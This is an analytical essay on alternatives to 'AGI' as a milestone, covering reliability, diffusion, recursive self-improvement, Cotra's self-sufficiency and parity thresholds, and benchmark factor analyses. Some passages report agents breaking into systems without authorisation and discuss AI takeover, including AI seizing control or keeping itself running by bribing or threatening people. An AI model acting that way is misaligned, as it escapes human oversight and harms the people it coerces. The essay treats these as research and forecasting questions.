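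Systems with the same test score can differ greatly in reliability. Narayanan gives the example of an agent that is 70% accurate. It may always succeed at seven kinds of task out of ten and always fail at the rest, so an office can give it those seven and have people do the other three. Or it may succeed 70% of the time at every kind of task. It would then have only a 17% chance of getting any given task right five times in a row, and would need supervision on everything. None of the agent benchmarks his team examined distinguishes between these two cases. The team also measured whether agents cope with small changes, whether they can tell that they have failed, and whether people can undo the damage from a failure. Across models from about two years, accuracy rose dramatically while reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points, though newer models may do better.

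How much time AI saves depends partly on how much of a job it speeds up. Narayanan divides software engineering into deciding what to build, writing and debugging the code, and delivering a product that someone is accountable for. He estimates that writing and debugging was only about a third of the work. If AI does that third ten times faster and the rest takes as long as before, a project that took 100 days will take 70. Even if coding were instant, the project would take 67 days. These figures assume that AI never gets much better at deciding and delivering, which is reasonable given his evidence but could well prove wrong.

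Measuring adoption takes more than counting the people who have access. In the 2025 guide, Narayanan and Kapoor write that "deployment is not diffusion", citing ChatGPT's "thinking" models, which fewer than 1% of users tried on a given day almost a year after their release. Effects on employment are the hardest to settle. Cheaper work can attract more customers, so the number of jobs may increase even while AI does more of each one. A company in financial trouble may also blame AI for layoffs it would have made anyway.

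Someone who gives each of the five parts an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones come true, should give all five together a chance of about 33%. This arithmetic can mislead, because anyone can make a prediction look unlikely by splitting it into enough parts. The parts also affect one another. An agent that rarely makes mistakes needs less checking, which makes it cheaper and easier to adopt, so the later parts should have high chances if the earlier ones come true. The 33% also covers only this route to ending office work. A collection of cheap, narrow programs might end it without anything that deserves to be called AGI.

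### When the builder is also the user

The division works well when slow organisations have to adopt a capability before it affects anything. AI research may be an exception, because a company that builds a model good at AI research can use it immediately, with no customers to persuade and few rules to change. The model could then help to build a better one, which could help to build a better one still, a process called recursive self-improvement.

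*On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, from the newsletter Hyperdimensional, reports that the leading American laboratories have begun automating large parts of their research and engineering. It predicts that their effective workforces will grow from a few thousand to hundreds of thousands, most of them machines. In *Automating AI Research*, Clark (2026) says he is reluctantly convinced that AI research will be automated from end to end, after which the future will be almost impossible to forecast. *When AI builds itself*, from Anthropic, which Clark co-founded, warns that full self-improvement might increase the risk of humans losing control.

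Better models could also speed up the later stages by writing the software that connects them to a firm's old systems or by training the staff, whereas electric generators did not help anyone redesign the factory. *AI is Not Normal Technology* accepts that the effects may come gradually at first, but argues that Narayanan and Kapoor move too quickly from "impacts arrive gradually" to the claim that AI is continuous with past technologies.

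Narayanan and Kapoor have answered this objection several times, and their emphasis has shifted. In May 2025 they argued that AI research has its own bottlenecks, such as the cost of computing, the need for real-world data, and researchers' habit of crowding around popular ideas. They admitted that they could be wrong, in which case self-improvement might cause "some discontinuities in impact". But they pointed out that definitions of AGI don't capture this possibility, because a system could be AGI and still be far from improving itself, or be close to improving itself without being AGI.

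That September they explained why they had written so little about recursive self-improvement. This had surprised Scott Alexander, a co-author of the *AI 2027* scenario of very rapid progress, because he considered the subject central to the disagreement. They replied that the limits on AI's power are mostly outside the system, so it can't remove them by improving its own design. In a footnote, they conceded that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if somebody achieves recursive self-improvement.

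By July 2026 Narayanan was telling researchers to take the possibility seriously. He divided the usual story into four kinds of progress (recursive self-improvement, human-like AI, AI that transforms the economy, and superintelligence) and argued that none implies any of the others. A self-improving system might soon make models much faster and cheaper, because a computer can check speed and cost automatically, but it can't check creativity that way. Nor could such a system cure cancer by itself, because a new treatment often needs 10 to 15 years of clinical trials with thousands of patients. He also noted that "self-improvement" is as loose a term as "AGI". It can mean an automatic search through small adjustments, which programs have done for years, or a replacement for hundreds of thousands of researchers.

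Other writers reach similar conclusions. Technologik's *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* separates faster progress in models from the wider effects on society, and suggests that many of the barriers between the two will probably remain as models improve. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* treats self-improvement as real but argues that it doesn't lead to a sudden takeoff.

An experiment by Narayanan's team bears on whether the capability is close. The team gave AI agents a few thousand dollars and a machine learning problem from a finished but unreleased paper, so the agents couldn't look up the answer and the reviewers had already thought about the problem for months. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) reports that these expert reviewers "unambiguously" rejected the agents' papers. But two case studies are very little evidence. *At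 a glance*, the team's own list of essays, describes the results as early, and the team plans to repeat the experiment with better models. The experiment also doesn't show what would follow if the agents succeeded.

If AI systems automated AI research and progress then accelerated sharply, there would be a capability threshold with enormous consequences, and the fourth step of the argument, as Narayanan and Kapoor first stated it, would be false. But that threshold still wouldn't be AGI, because a system could automate AI research and be useless at judging whether two words rhyme, a skill worth a few points on the scale of Hendrycks and colleagues. People worried about automated research should therefore watch for it specifically and use that name for it.

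Another of Narayanan's revisions is harder to accept. In the 2026 keynote he agrees with those who say AGI is already here, in the sense that existing models are enough to transform the economy once people remove the remaining barriers over a couple of decades. He says that laboratory work won't remove these barriers, but the first one he names is reliability, which depends partly on how developers train their models, and he recommends changes to that training. Saying that AGI is already here also conflicts with the 2025 essay's position that people could identify AGI only in retrospect. If the effects are a couple of decades away, it is too early to say that today's models were enough.

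### Access that nobody gave

Narayanan and Kapoor's account of power has a different weakness. They treat power as something people give to a system, but a capable system may also take it. In several incidents in 2026, AI agents got into computer systems that nobody had authorised them to enter. An agent that finds a flaw in a network can gain more access than the owner intended, so its power depends partly on its capability.

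They answer that people can control AI even without alignment, meaning without first making sure that its goals match their own. In the 2025 guide they wrote that this "doesn't even seem particularly hard" and needs no scientific breakthroughs. The incidents make it hard to keep claiming that control is easy, though they don't show that it is impossible, and better security might have prevented them. In November 2026, Kapoor and colleagues recommended a broad set of defences that includes alignment but centres on resilience, society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. This is consistent with Narayanan and Kapoor's earlier recommendations and doesn't depend on control being easy.

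In reply to people who hope alignment will make it safe for AI systems to own companies and fire staff, Narayanan has also argued that such a world would already be a catastrophe for human dignity and democratic government, however well aligned the systems were. That is a strong reason not to hand companies over to AI, but it doesn't help with a system that gets its access by breaking in.

Even so, a program that can only break into computers may be more dangerous than a highly capable general system that cannot, so the objection does not support using AGI as the warning sign. It supports testing for that skill directly and not assuming that a system has only the power its owners meant it to have.

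### Opposite reasons for the same split

People who expect AI to change the world very soon often want this split as much as those who doubt it will. Karnofsky thought in 2016 that there was at least a 10% chance of transformative AI within 20 years, and he wanted a term that covered every route to it. Amodei avoids "AGI" to make his predictions more precise, and Cotra has proposed her own milestones. They worry that people waiting for a machine that can do everything will miss one that does a few important things.

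Narayanan and Kapoor have the opposite concern, that people will see an impressive machine and assume its effects will soon follow. But they don't want the gap between capability and effects to become an excuse for complacency. Kapoor and colleagues complain that "technological determinists", who include many heads of AI companies and some of the industry's fiercest critics, expect superintelligence to remove every obstacle. The determinists' opponents point to an obstacle, such as the years that clinical trials take, and don't ask whether it could be reduced. Kapoor and colleagues would ask whether people could make trials faster, perhaps by testing some drugs in computer simulations.

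The two groups also disagree about the order of events. Karnofsky allowed that a transformation could come before AGI, caused by systems too specialised to count as AGI. Narayanan and Kapoor expect it to come long after systems that some people already call AGI.

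## Milestones proposed in place of AGI

The moderator of a New York panel on the future of AI defined AGI as AI that can do everything humans can do, and asked the ten panellists whether it was more likely than not by 2030. About seven thought so. A few questions later, eight said AI would create more jobs than it destroyed over the next ten years. Ajeya Cotra, a panellist who now works at METR, which tests what AI systems can do, told the podcast 80,000 Hours that when she asked some of them about this, they backed off and said we more or less had AGI already.

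The panellists heard a definition of AGI but kept using their own, which suggests that defining the term each time may not prevent confusion. The alternative is to avoid the term and name the specific event being discussed.

### Toner's four substitutes

Toner lists four events that people may have in mind when they say everything will change after AGI, and explains why each would matter.

One proposed milestone is fully automated AI research, which could lead to an "intelligence explosion", a very fast form of recursive self-improvement. Another is AI as adaptable as humans, which Toner says could cause massive job losses that never reverse. Presumably the losses would last because people who lost their jobs to machines in the past could move to work that machines couldn't do, but this AI could learn the new work as easily as they could. Narayanan, in his newsletter AI as Normal Technology,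 denies that any milestone in a laboratory will suddenly put everyone out of work. Toner doesn't say how fast the losses would come, so they may both be right.

Her list also includes self-sufficient AI, which wouldn't need people for energy, chips or anything else, and so could dispense with people altogether. The last item is AI that is conscious or has moral status for some other reason, so that people ought to consider its interests for its own sake. Toner says this *should* radically change how people treat AI, but people might not notice or care that it had happened.

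AI could reach these milestones years apart and in almost any order. For example, a system might automate AI research but be unable to work in a mine, or be conscious but do nearly all tasks badly.

Toner recommends that people who expect AI to transform the world describe the transformed world instead. Her examples include civilisation's energy output growing tenfold every year, space probes leaving for other stars at nearly the speed of light, and "all the humans are dead". She prefers energy to economic statistics because some of those who have thought most about the subject believe that huge changes might not show up in the latter. Such events would be unmistakable, but they would come much too late to serve as a warning, especially human extinction.

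### Self-sufficient AI

In *Self-sufficient AI*, Cotra (2026) had already defined one of these milestones more fully. In her definition, a population of AI systems, together with the chips, power plants and robots that sustain it, is self-sufficient if it could keep making copies of itself indefinitely after every human suddenly died.

She describes what this would take in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence. Just to stay switched on, the systems would have to direct robots that repaired the power grid and the buildings housing the chips. At first they might make more copies of themselves by rewriting their software to run on less hardware. Eventually they would have to mine high-purity quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips, and construct buildings to house them. In the long run they would also have to find new materials and protect themselves against rare disasters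 such as geomagnetic storms.

Cotra chose self-sufficiency as a milestone because she studies whether AI could take over the world. An AI that killed everyone before it was self-sufficient would not survive either. But she warns against waiting for self-sufficiency before taking precautions, since AI systems might seize control while they still needed people for physical work.

Nobody can run the test. Cotra expects a period in which AI does most of the research, robots are widespread, and it is unclear whether the few remaining human workers could be replaced.

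### Adequacy, parity and supremacy

In April, Cotra (2026) proposed a more general scheme in *Six milestones for AI automation*. She points out that for someone who expects powerful AI within a few years, a small change of definition can double or triple the forecast. She had defined fully automated AI research as the point at which the leading company could fire all its technical staff and lose less than 25% of its speed. She admits that the 25% is arbitrary, and the new scheme replaces it with three non-arbitrary thresholds.

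Each milestone is defined by imagining that the humans, or the AIs, vanish from some sector of the economy. AI reaches *adequacy* when the sector could produce anything at all without humans. It reaches *parity* when losing the AIs would reduce output more than losing the humans would. It reaches *supremacy* when output would rise if the humans left.

The figures below are invented. They show progress in AI research at five dates, with the output of humans and AIs working together set to 100 at each date.

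| Stage | Together | AIs without humans | Humans without AIs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before adequacy | 100 | 0 | 60 |
| Adequacy | 100 | 2 | 40 |
| Parity | 100 | 30 | 29 |
| Cotra's earlier "full automation" | 100 | 76 | 15 |
| Supremacy | 100 | 101 | 5 |

In the first row, AI is already very useful, since researchers would lose 40% of their output without it. It still falls short of adequacy because it produces nothing on its own. Cotra says farming has always been in this position. Without machinery, yields would probably fall by well over 90%, but without people they would fall by 100%, because tractors need drivers. The two losses can add up to more than 100% because people and machines make each other more productive. At parity in this example, they add up to 141%.

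Computers have reached supremacy in chess. A person working with a computer can still draw against a computer alone by accepting every move their computer suggests, but the person adds nothing to the play and costs money to support.

The scheme has an advantage over definitions based on "most economically valuable work" because it measures a whole sector's output, so it doesn't need a list of tasks and still works if the tasks change. But parity is less impressive than it sounds, because it partly measures how dependent people have become. If farmers without machinery could grow only 5% of today's crops, machines that grew 6% by themselves would have reached the equivalent of parity. A company could also bring parity closer without improving its AI, by letting its engineers forget how to program.

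Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* bases parity on a slightly different choice, between firing all the humans and going back to the AI of 2020, so readers don't have to imagine AI research with no AI in it. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) applies a similar idea to coding alone. Its "Automated Coder" exists when the leading AI company would rather fire its software engineers than give up AI for coding.

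### Six dates and a disagreement

Cotra applies the three thresholds to two sectors, AI research and AI production, which gives six milestones. AI production covers chips, chip factories, the machines inside those factories, power plants, and everything else needed to make and run AI.

In April 2026 she thought AI had probably not reached adequacy in research. If agents replaced all the researchers, she expected them to get stuck and progress to stop within weeks. She wouldn't have been totally shocked to be wrong, and she expected adequacy within a couple of years. Her median date for research parity was early 2030, according to Redwood Research. She thought supremacy would follow within another year, because parity would effectively put millions of researchers to work on AI instead of thousands.

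She wrote in Planned Obsolescence that the resulting systems would probably learn new skills, including how to operate robots, from far less data. Production adequacy, parity and supremacy would then depend mainly on building enough robots and deploying them widely enough. Her median estimate for production parity was mid-2032. Production adequacy can't come later than parity, since AI has to produce something alone before it can produce more than humans do alone. Production supremacy would come last. By then, she thinks, human involvement would hinder any physical goal whose success an alien could judge, such as mining ore or winning a war.

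The difference between two milestones' median dates is a poor estimate of the time between them. Each step has some chance of taking very long, and these chances accumulate, which pushes the later medians back. The Redwood post gives a median date for research parity about three and a half years before its median for AI that beats top experts at all remote work. If parity arrives before 2035, however, the post gives an expected gap of only about 1.75 years.

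The April dates may already be too late. In November, Cotra wrote in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that a METR report on Anthropic, taken at face value, implied much shorter timelines than most outside researchers had projected.

The journalist Timothy B. Lee thinks even the older dates are far too early, at least for anything that involves the physical world. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, he and Cotra debate when AI will be self-sufficient. Cotra thinks it is more likely than not to happen within ten years. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance of happening within twenty years and a 10% or 20% chance of never happening. His median estimate is fifty years.

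Lee bases his view mostly on watching robots. Six years earlier he had visited a university where small wheeled robots delivered lunch, and he wrote that they seemed about to spread everywhere. The company has grown a lot, but the robots still aren't everywhere. He thinks humanoid robots are much further behind, because they have poor hands and break down. A robot that goes back to the factory after a week with a worn-out elbow can't replace a person who can work for thirty years.

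Cotra thinks robots' brains limit them more than their bodies do. She asked Lee whether one could simply extrapolate production once everyone agreed that the bodies were good enough. Suppose factories make 10,000 good humanoid robots this year and double their output every year. They will have made about five million after nine years and will pass 100 million in the fourteenth. Cotra's ten years therefore look possible if an AI population needs a few million robots, but too short if it needs 100 million. The calculation assumes that the old robots still work, which Lee doubts.

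He also doubts that AI systems would know enough. If everyone in the chip industry disappeared and left the machines and textbooks behind, he thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because so much of the knowledge is in the heads of people who each look after one machine. Cotra replies that companies will train AI on this knowledge because it is profitable, and that a sufficiently intelligent system could read the textbooks, do the job badly at first, and improve by trial and error. That seems plausible for one machine, but less so for thousands that depend on one another and are all breaking down at once.

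Cotra and Lee would both watch how many humanoid robots companies make. Cotra would also look for better robotic hands and for machines doing more of the work of producing AI, while Lee would look at what the robots cost and how easily people can repair them. Lee would take a rapid increase in cheap, reliable humanoids as a sign that he was wrong, even if their hands were bad. If companies instead build specialised machines and hire a person for the remaining 1% of the job, he expects people to stay essential.

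Cotra also suggests a weaker milestone that may be more useful, based on how many people it takes to keep a given population of AI systems running. She guesses that it takes tens of millions today. If it took only a few thousand, an AI might be able to keep itself running by bribing or threatening them. People could try to estimate this number, unlike self-sufficiency, every year, long before it reaches zero.

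### Artificial capable intelligence

Suleyman proposed "artificial capable intelligence" as a more practical substitute in *The Coming Wave*, his 2023 book with Bhaskar. He uses the term for AI that can achieve complicated goals with very little supervision, and places it between the chatbots of the time and AGI. His test is whether a system can turn $100,000 into $1 million. The system would have to find out what people want to buy online, design a product, negotiate with a manufacturer and run the sales, with people helping only with some approvals and legal formalities.

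The test does not measure consciousness, generality or what happens inside the machine. Passing it requires a bank account, so it measures power in Narayanan and Kapoor's sense as well as capability. The result also depends on competition. Steve Newman objects in *Toward Better AI Milestones* (Second Thoughts, 2023) that once AI can exploit any such opportunity, rivals will compete until it is no longer profitable. The first system to discover a craze for a certain phone case might make a million, but a thousand copies of that system all selling the same case would not.

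Most people would fail the test too, so an AI's failure shows little. A more modest version, such as running a vending machine at a profit, may be more informative. In January 2026, Planned Obsolescence said that Claude Opus 4.5 couldn't yet do this.

### What each milestone describes

Some milestones describe only what a system can do. The "superhuman coder" in AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* is a system that would let a company use 5% of its computing budget to run thirty times as many agents as it has research engineers, with each agent finishing coding tasks thirty times as fast as the company's best engineer. For a company with 100 engineers, that would be like having 90,000 copies of the best one. Cotra's "top-human-expert-dominating AI" is a system that beats every human expert at tasks people can do remotely on a computer.

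| Milestone | What it describes | What else it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | Capability | The cost of computing |
| Top-human-expert-dominating AI | Capability | Which tasks count |
| AI as adaptable as humans | Capability | Which humans |
| Fully automated AI research | Capability and deployment | How the company organises its work |
| Adequacy, parity, supremacy | Capability and deployment | How far people rely on AI |
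| Self-sufficient AI | Capability and deployment | Robots that somebody has already built |
| Artificial capable intelligence | Capability | Access to money; competitors |
| Energy output growing tenfold a year | Social effect | Everything |
| AI with moral status | None of these | A theory of which beings matter |

Even the division between capability and deployment depends on how a milestone is defined. Redwood's version of production parity gives AI systems a brief period after the humans leave to repurpose existing robots and factories. The longer that period, the less earlier deployment matters. In research, earlier deployment hardly matters because a company can start another thousand agents in an afternoon.

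Cotra acknowledges that self-sufficient AI depends on both what AI systems can do and what people let them do. AI systems might be able to run the power grid and still not outlast humans, because people had kept that job for themselves. She calls this "a feature rather than a bug". AI companies and chip makers have strong reasons to automate their own work, and she doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would delay them by more than a couple of years. If others expect a longer delay, she considers that an important disagreement about the future and wants a forecast that reveals it.

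The median dates Lee and Cotra gave show that they disagree, but not what they disagree about. Lee wrote that he wouldn't be surprised if AI had the necessary *cognitive* abilities within ten years, so the forty-year gap between their medians largely reflects a disagreement about robots. A reader who saw only the two dates would probably conclude that Lee thinks much less of AI's intelligence than Cotra does.

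In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, Scott Alexander forecasts capability and adoption separately. He gives a 50% chance that AI will be able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs by 2034. He also gives a 50% chance that the "diffusion gap", the time from that point until AI actually does half of them, will last less than ten years. Someone who disagrees with him can say which forecast is wrong. Cotra's combined date is still the one that matters to people worried about AI outliving humanity, so it may be best to give it along with the dates of its parts.

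### Flukes and vague replacements

Any milestone defined as the first time an AI does X can be met by a fluke. Newman's example is *The Policeman's Beard Is Half Constructed*, a 1984 book of stories, poems and aphorisms written by a simple program called Racter. By that standard, AI became a published author that year, even though people were interested in the book only because a computer had written it, and Racter could do almost nothing else that authors do.

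The same applies to Suleyman's test. If 200 teams each try with a mediocre system that has a 1% chance of making the million by luck, there is about an 87% chance that at least one succeeds. Newman would wait for several successes in different fields. Cotra's thresholds are less likely to be met by luck, since a whole sector can't run on it for long.

Newman thinks a good milestone should be clear, indicate real impact, measure its target directly, and be impossible to meet by a shortcut. Most of his own proposals fail these tests. He considered measuring the share of open requests on public software projects that AI could handle, but realised that AI would soon clear those, so the share would always be close to zero. Only two proposals seemed to him to pass: a top score on the Putnam mathematics competition and doing the laundry in a stranger's house. Astra's results on harder mathematics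 suggest that the Putnam score is no longer much of an obstacle, though offices have changed little.

More important milestones are often harder to observe. Narayanan and Kapoor write in AI Snake Oil that the atomic bomb had "observability". Research adequacy has almost none because, as Cotra says, no company would hand its research over to AI systems that could barely do it. Redwood Research expects full automation of AI research to be relatively easy to recognise, but mainly for the companies' employees, so outsiders would have to rely on what they report. Epoch AI has tried to make the milestone easier to measure by dividing AI research into more than sixty tasks and rating how far current AI automates each, from 0 to 5. This helps, but a company that had automated all but one of the tasks might still need a person to do the last one.

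The new terms can also be as vague as the old one. "As adaptable as humans" doesn't specify which humans, and young children learn some things faster than their parents do. The meaning of "superintelligence" is already becoming less precise. Toner uses it for AI far smarter than humans in most or all ways, while Zvi, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, applies it to systems that can fully automate AI research, which might be much narrower. "AI that could take over from humanity" and "AI that has made half of all people permanently unemployable" are vague too. People could argue for years about whether the first had been reached, and nobody could tell at the time whether the unemployment was permanent.

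A forecaster could choose a stricter milestone, such as AI that can replace 99% of the jobs people now do entirely from home. The date may then depend on the last few jobs, perhaps ones that the law or customers reserve for humans. Those jobs don't matter to someone who wants to know how long there is to make AI safe. That person would still have to estimate how many years before or after the milestone the danger comes.

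## Whether AI abilities rise together

The time between milestones depends largely on whether AI's abilities improve together. Toner's case against the term "AGI" assumes they don't. If a system reached human level at proving theorems, keeping accounts, reading clocks and making coffee in the same year, it would hardly matter which definition of AGI people used.

Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on the others, so the scores rise together. So far, however, the scores have not all reached human level at the same time.

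### Looking for a common factor

Researchers start with a table of scores that has a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. They put the columns on the same scale by subtracting each column's average and dividing by its standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores spread. Then they calculate the correlation between every pair of columns. The correlation is 1 if two sets of scores rise exactly in step, and 0 if neither helps to predict the other.

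The next step is usually principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the columns that captures as much of the variation between models as possible. This sum is called the first component, and its share of the total variance shows how well a single number per model could replace the whole table. With twelve unrelated tests, the share would be about a twelfth, or 8%. If every pair of the twelve had a correlation of 0.79, the share would be (1 + 11 × 0.79) / 12, or about 81%. Factor analysis, a closely related method, separates the variation that tests share from the variation specific to each.

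Psychologists found g in people in much the same way. The first component typically accounts for 40–60% of the variance in human test scores, according to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*. The figure is usually higher for AI models.

The largest analysis in the table below is Ilić and Gignac's 2024 study, which Kearns (2026) reviews in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) and Zhu's *One Capability or Many?* (2026) both draw on Artificial Analysis, a leaderboard whose operator tests every model with the same harness. For *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026), Zeng and Papailiopoulos collected scores from company announcements and public leaderboards.

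| Study | Models | Benchmarks | Variance in the first component or factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | 79% |
| Zeng and Papailiopoulos | 42 | 4 | 90% |
| *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* | 19 | 5 | 90% |

The first component captures the highest shares of variance in analyses with the fewest tests. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, Greg Burnham analyzed a more varied set of benchmarks and found that the first component captured only about half the variance.

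The row for Zeng and Papailiopoulos covers only a small part of their data. Their full table has 84 models and 133 benchmarks, but fewer than a quarter of the cells contain a score, because nobody runs every test on every model. Zeng and Papailiopoulos hid some of the known scores and tried to predict them from the others. Their predictions were best when they described each model with two numbers, with a median error of 4.6 points. One number ranks the models by general strength. The other separates kinds of task, with coding and long documents at one end and web research and competition mathematics at the other.

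Zhu's study bears more directly on AGI because four of its twelve benchmarks imitate paid professional work or the use of software tools. These four did not form a separate factor under the rule Zhu had fixed in advance. A model's average on the other eleven benchmarks predicted 77% of the variation in its score on a work-like one. Describing the model with three numbers instead raised this to 81%, but the advantage disappeared when Zhu switched to a different family of prediction methods. Models that are good at exams are therefore usually good at tests that resemble work, too.

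### The effect of the calendar

Some of this agreement comes from comparing old models with new ones. A 2019 model does worse than a 2025 model on almost any test, and Epoch AI warns that a wide range of release dates raises the correlations between test scores. In its data, the median correlation was 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories.

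Zhu found that release date alone accounted for about half the variation in the main factor. Removing its effect lowered that factor's share of the common variance from 74.5% to 59.6%, though the uncertainty was wide enough that there may have been no fall. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* reports a similar fall, from 90% to 77%. A common factor remained in both analyses. For the dispute about AGI, removing the effect of time may be a mistake, since the question is whether abilities improve together over time.

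*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* also suggests that the factor is weakening. On four benchmarks, the first component accounted for 92% of the variance among eight models from 2023 and early 2024, but only 64% among the latest four. Four models are far too few, as the paper acknowledges.

Its other evidence of specialisation is that, once the first component is removed, most of the remaining correlations between five tests are negative, averaging −0.24. But the five tests have almost equal weights in that component, so the remainders of each model's scores must add up to roughly zero. If these remainders vary by about the same amount on each test, this alone produces an average correlation of about −0.25. The average is therefore not evidence of specialisation, though the correlations between individual pairs of tests may still be informative.

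### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The best-known attempt to put general capability on one scale is the Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI. It addresses the difficulty of comparing models when new ones get nearly full marks on old benchmarks, old ones score close to zero on new benchmarks, and many pairs of models have no benchmark in common.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, solve this with a formula for the score a model should get:

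score = σ(α × (C − D))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α is how steeply scores climb as capability rises, and σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0% and 100%. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. A computer adjusts C, D and α together until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the real ones. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Models tested on both an old and a new benchmark link the two.

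On their scale, GPT-4o has a capability of 1.77 and GPT-5 has 2.65. For an imaginary benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 3, the formula gives a score of 33% for GPT-4o and 88% for GPT-5. If the difficulty is 4 and the slope stays the same, the scores are 0.1% and 1.7%.

Epoch AI sets the scale of its published index so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150, and it includes only models with at least four benchmark results. A score means nothing by itself, but a ten-point gain should be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. Epoch AI also has separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. A model that scores 160 in mathematics and 155 overall is as good at mathematics as one would expect of a model that scores 160 overall.

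The formula fits well where there are plenty of data, accounting for an average of 81% of the variation on benchmarks with more than 40 scores. But its errors follow a pattern. Several Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that uses images, while Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on the image benchmark. Ho and colleagues say that one number can't fully describe what a model can do. They used one because it was simple and they wanted to see how well it would work.

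### A perfect correlation and a large gap

Suppose three successive models score 60, 75 and 90 on one test and 10, 15 and 20 on another, and that people score 80 on both. If we subtract each test's average and divide by its standard deviation, both sets of scores become −1, 0, 1. The correlation is perfect, and the first component captures all the variance. But the newest model beats people on the first test and gets only a quarter of their score on the second. If each new model adds five points on the second test, it will take twelve more models to match people.

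Even a strong common factor can't show that abilities will reach human level together, because the analysis compares models with one another and its first step discards the absolute level of their scores. The Epoch index does track how hard each benchmark is for models, but a benchmark that is hard for models may be easy for people.

Researchers need human scores to measure the gaps. In *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, Morris, Dan Altman and colleagues (2026) propose expressing each of a model's results as the number of standard deviations above or below the human average, with extreme values capped. The model's jaggedness is the standard deviation of those numbers. A model that was worse than people by the same amount at everything would have a jaggedness of zero.

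They illustrate the method with two tests. Gemini 2.5 Pro was 1.99 standard deviations above the human average on AIME, a mathematics contest, and 1.02 below it on Chollet's first set of ARC-AGI puzzles, which gives a jaggedness of 1.50. These results also show why the Epoch index couldn't simply include a single score for humans. In its formula, a higher capability means a higher score on every benchmark, so humans would have to rank below Gemini to fit the contest result and above it to fit the puzzle result. Using the same people for both tests wouldn't resolve this, because the contest average comes from an expert group and most adults would do worse on the contest.

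### How uneven current systems are

A Google model earned a gold medal at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, but the best model on a test of reading analog clocks got about half of them right, compared with 90.1% for people. Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance* (2026), a chapter of its annual AI survey, reports both results. The contrast is even greater for physical work, where robots succeeded at 89.4% of tasks in a standard simulation but only 12% of real household tasks.

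According to OpenAI's figures in the AGI Society paper, Astra scored 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4 and 72.6% on operating a computer, but only 41.4% on AutomationBench, a test of office automation. The gap doesn't prove much by itself, since full marks may simply be harder to get on the office test. Still, hardly anyone could solve the mathematics problems, whereas millions of people do office work for a living, so a person with Astra's mix of abilities would be very unusual. Measuring how far Astra falls short of office workers would require giving them the same test.

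### Whether the gaps are closing

Some gaps have narrowed fast. Stanford HAI reports that the best accuracy on OSWorld, a test of everyday computer tasks, rose from roughly 12% to 66.3%, within six percentage points of human accuracy. (Astra's 72.6% comes from a later version of the test, so it isn't directly comparable.) In the example by Morris and colleagues, jaggedness fell from 1.50 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.91 for Gemini 3 Pro because the score on the puzzles had risen above the human average.

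That fall is less impressive than it looks, because the contest has only 15 questions and a perfect score is 2.50 standard deviations above the human average. Gemini 3 Pro was already at 2.29, so it could hardly pull further ahead in mathematics on this test, however able it was. Any measure based on tests with a maximum score will make models look smoother as they approach that maximum. Morris and colleagues offer the two-test comparison only as an illustration.

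A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task would take a person. Time horizons avoid this ceiling as long as there are longer tasks to try. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) put the mid-2025 horizons for software, mathematics and science questions at between 50 and more than 200 minutes, doubling every two to six months. Horizons for using a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter but growing at similar rates, so the relative gap was roughly constant. At one doubling every four months, that gap amounts to a lag of about two years. The horizon for self-driving was growing much more slowly, doubling about every 20 months.

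AI's abilities also vary widely across physical tasks. Stanford HAI reports that Waymo's driverless cars were making about 450,000 trips a week in five American cities, though in generally good weather and with people available to take over remotely. Household robots have no comparable record of use.

### Two explanations for the common factor

Whether the remaining gaps will close by themselves depends on why scores rise together. Burnham describes two possibilities. In a "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs how well models do at tasks that seem unrelated, so improving it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers work on them all at once because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds.

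Burnham takes the second component in his data as slight evidence for the contingent world. It separates models that are good at agentic tasks but weak at vision and advanced mathematics from models with the opposite profile. He named it "Claudiness" after a colleague immediately recognised the pattern as "Claude". Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents, and this had not also made its models exceptional at mathematics. Burnham gives more weight to developers' heavy spending on specialised training data, which would be less necessary if one underlying ability drove performance on every task. Even in the contingent world, he notes, companies with enough money could keep every score rising by paying for each improvement.

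People who treat AGI as a measurable property can fairly conclude that models differ in something like general capability, and that it extends to tests resembling paid work. This supports tracking progress on a single scale, but not treating a point on that scale as human level or assuming that a model with a high total, such as on the ten-domain score of Hendrycks and colleagues, has no serious weakness. People who want to split the term can conclude that a system may meet one definition long before another, but a model's results on a few tests predict the rest too well for its abilities to be unrelated.

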